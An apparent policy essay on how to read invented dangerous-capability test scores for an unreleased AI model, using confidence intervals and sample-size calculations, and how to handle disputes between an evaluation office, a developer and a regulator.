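Suppose an office gives an unreleased model 20 dangerous hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The regulator must consider restrictions if the model completes 8 or more. The office's testers report 9. The developer runs similar tasks with simpler software around the model and gets 6. These numbers are invented.

If the tasks are a fair sample of a larger set, the office can estimate how often the model would succeed across the whole set. A common method is the 95% Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96:

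(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for 9 out of 20 runs from 26% to 66%, which overlaps a great deal with the interval for 6 out of 20, from 15% to 52%. If both setups had the same true success rate of 37.5%, the teams would still get results at least three tasks apart about 40% of the time. A three-task gap is therefore too small for the developer to claim it has refuted the office, or for the office to claim that its own tools made the difference.

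Neither result shows which side of the threshold the model is on. The threshold, 8 out of 20, is 40%, and both intervals include it, as would the interval for any score from 4 to 12. A model with a true rate of 30% would score 8 or more in about 23% of such tests, and one with a true rate of 45% would score below 8 in about 25%. The regulator should therefore treat the threshold as a rule about when to act, and choose it with both kinds of error in mind. A regulator that waited until the whole interval was above 40% would not act until the model had completed 13 of the 20 tasks.

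More tasks would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 45% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, each side would need roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.15² ≈ 160 tasks

Running the same 20 tasks eight times would not be equivalent to running 160 new ones, because the original 20 might be unusually easy or hard. If a specialist needs two days to write and check each new task, 160 tasks take 320 working days, so the office has to prepare a reserve long before any dispute. It can also compare the two runs task by task with almost no extra work. If the same three tasks account for the whole gap, and all three need the extra software, engineers can check that software first.

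### The dispute day by day

The day-by-day account below is also invented and assumes the safeguards are already in force. The office registered its tools, scoring and threshold before the test. A second body holds a sealed set of 160 reserve tasks, some of which it wrote.

On day 0 the office sends the developer and the regulator the same written notice, with the score, the tools and the logs. Notifying both at once avoids a repeat of 1956, when the company saw the advisers' letter and the state of Michigan did not. The developer has until day 7 to comment. It reports its own score of 6 and says the office gave the model software no ordinary customer has. It also points out a typing error in one task, which the office corrects in a public log of requested changes. The correction doesn't affect the score.

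Because the parties disagree about a result close to the threshold, a repeat test starts automatically on day 8, without anyone having to ask a minister for permission. The second body runs the 160 reserve tasks twice, once with each side's software, and finishes on day 21. The model completes 77 tasks with the office's software (48%, with an interval of 41–56%) and 47 with the developer's (29%, with an interval of 23–37%). Each team was roughly right about its own setup, and the larger samples put one rate above 40% and the other below it.

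That changes the dispute from one about numbers to one about whether a criminal group could build the better software, and how soon. The evaluators can say what it would cost to build, but someone accountable to voters has to decide whether the public needs protection from people willing to pay that much.

The office publishes its report on day 30, whatever the minister thinks of it. The published report includes both scores, the developer's objection and any dissent by the office's own staff, but leaves out the task details and the prompts. The regulator must respond by day 40. It might order stronger safeguards before release, or allow the release because few attackers could build the software, but it has to choose, give reasons and set a date for anything it promises. It can't justify allowing the release by claiming that the model scored 29% with the better software.

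The developer can appeal on technical grounds until day 47, and the panel answers by day 61. Legal arguments go to a court. The regulator's order stays in force meanwhile unless the panel finds an obvious error.

Sixty-one days is a long time in this industry. If the law doesn't let the regulator delay a release, the developer could start selling the model on day 2, and the dispute would be about a product already in use. Even so, customers and foreign regulators could act on the published repeat test.

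The order of the steps has to change when the danger is urgent. For example, if the model is already on sale and the office finds a jailbreak that lets strangers attack hospital networks, the regulator could restrict the model the same day for up to 14 days, after giving the developer a written summary of the evidence. The second body would start testing within 24 hours. The restriction would end on day 14 unless the regulator published its reasons for renewing it. Under that rule, the June 12 order against Fable 5 would have expired on June 26 unless the Commerce Department had published such reasons, but the controls lasted until June 30. The emergency power should also cover only the model and the weakness described in the evidence, which would have made it hard to include Mythos 5 without a separate reason.

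The process should also cover disputes in which outsiders think the office's score is too low. If the office had scored the model at 6 and university researchers had got 9, the developer would have been happy and nobody inside the process would have objected. The researchers should be able to trigger the same repeat test by showing their logs to the second body.

### What a government could do without a new agency

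A government could introduce much of this by instruction. A department can tell its testers to register their methods, publish within 30 days, log the changes that developers request and declare their interests. A minister can promise to answer each finding within ten days of publication. Such instructions can outlast several governments. The transportation department's procedure for replying to the accident board is an internal order, and the version it cancelled in July 2026 dated from 1994. That order had a statute behind it, though, and the next minister could cancel one that did not.

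Agreements could supply some of the remaining safeguards. AISI and CAISI could agree to repeat each other's disputed tests if the developers consent and foreign staff are allowed access. The contracts that give testers access to a model could also set the seven-day comment period and allow publication. An existing science academy could provide the three engineers for the appeal panel.

Only a legislature can give the office lasting protection against its own minister, including limits on dismissal, a right to publish that a minister can't cancel and a guaranteed minimum staff. Britain and the American states would also need new legislation to make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. The EU already has those powers, so the easiest improvement for the Commission would be to promise in writing, before using them, that it will publish its evaluations and explain its decisions.
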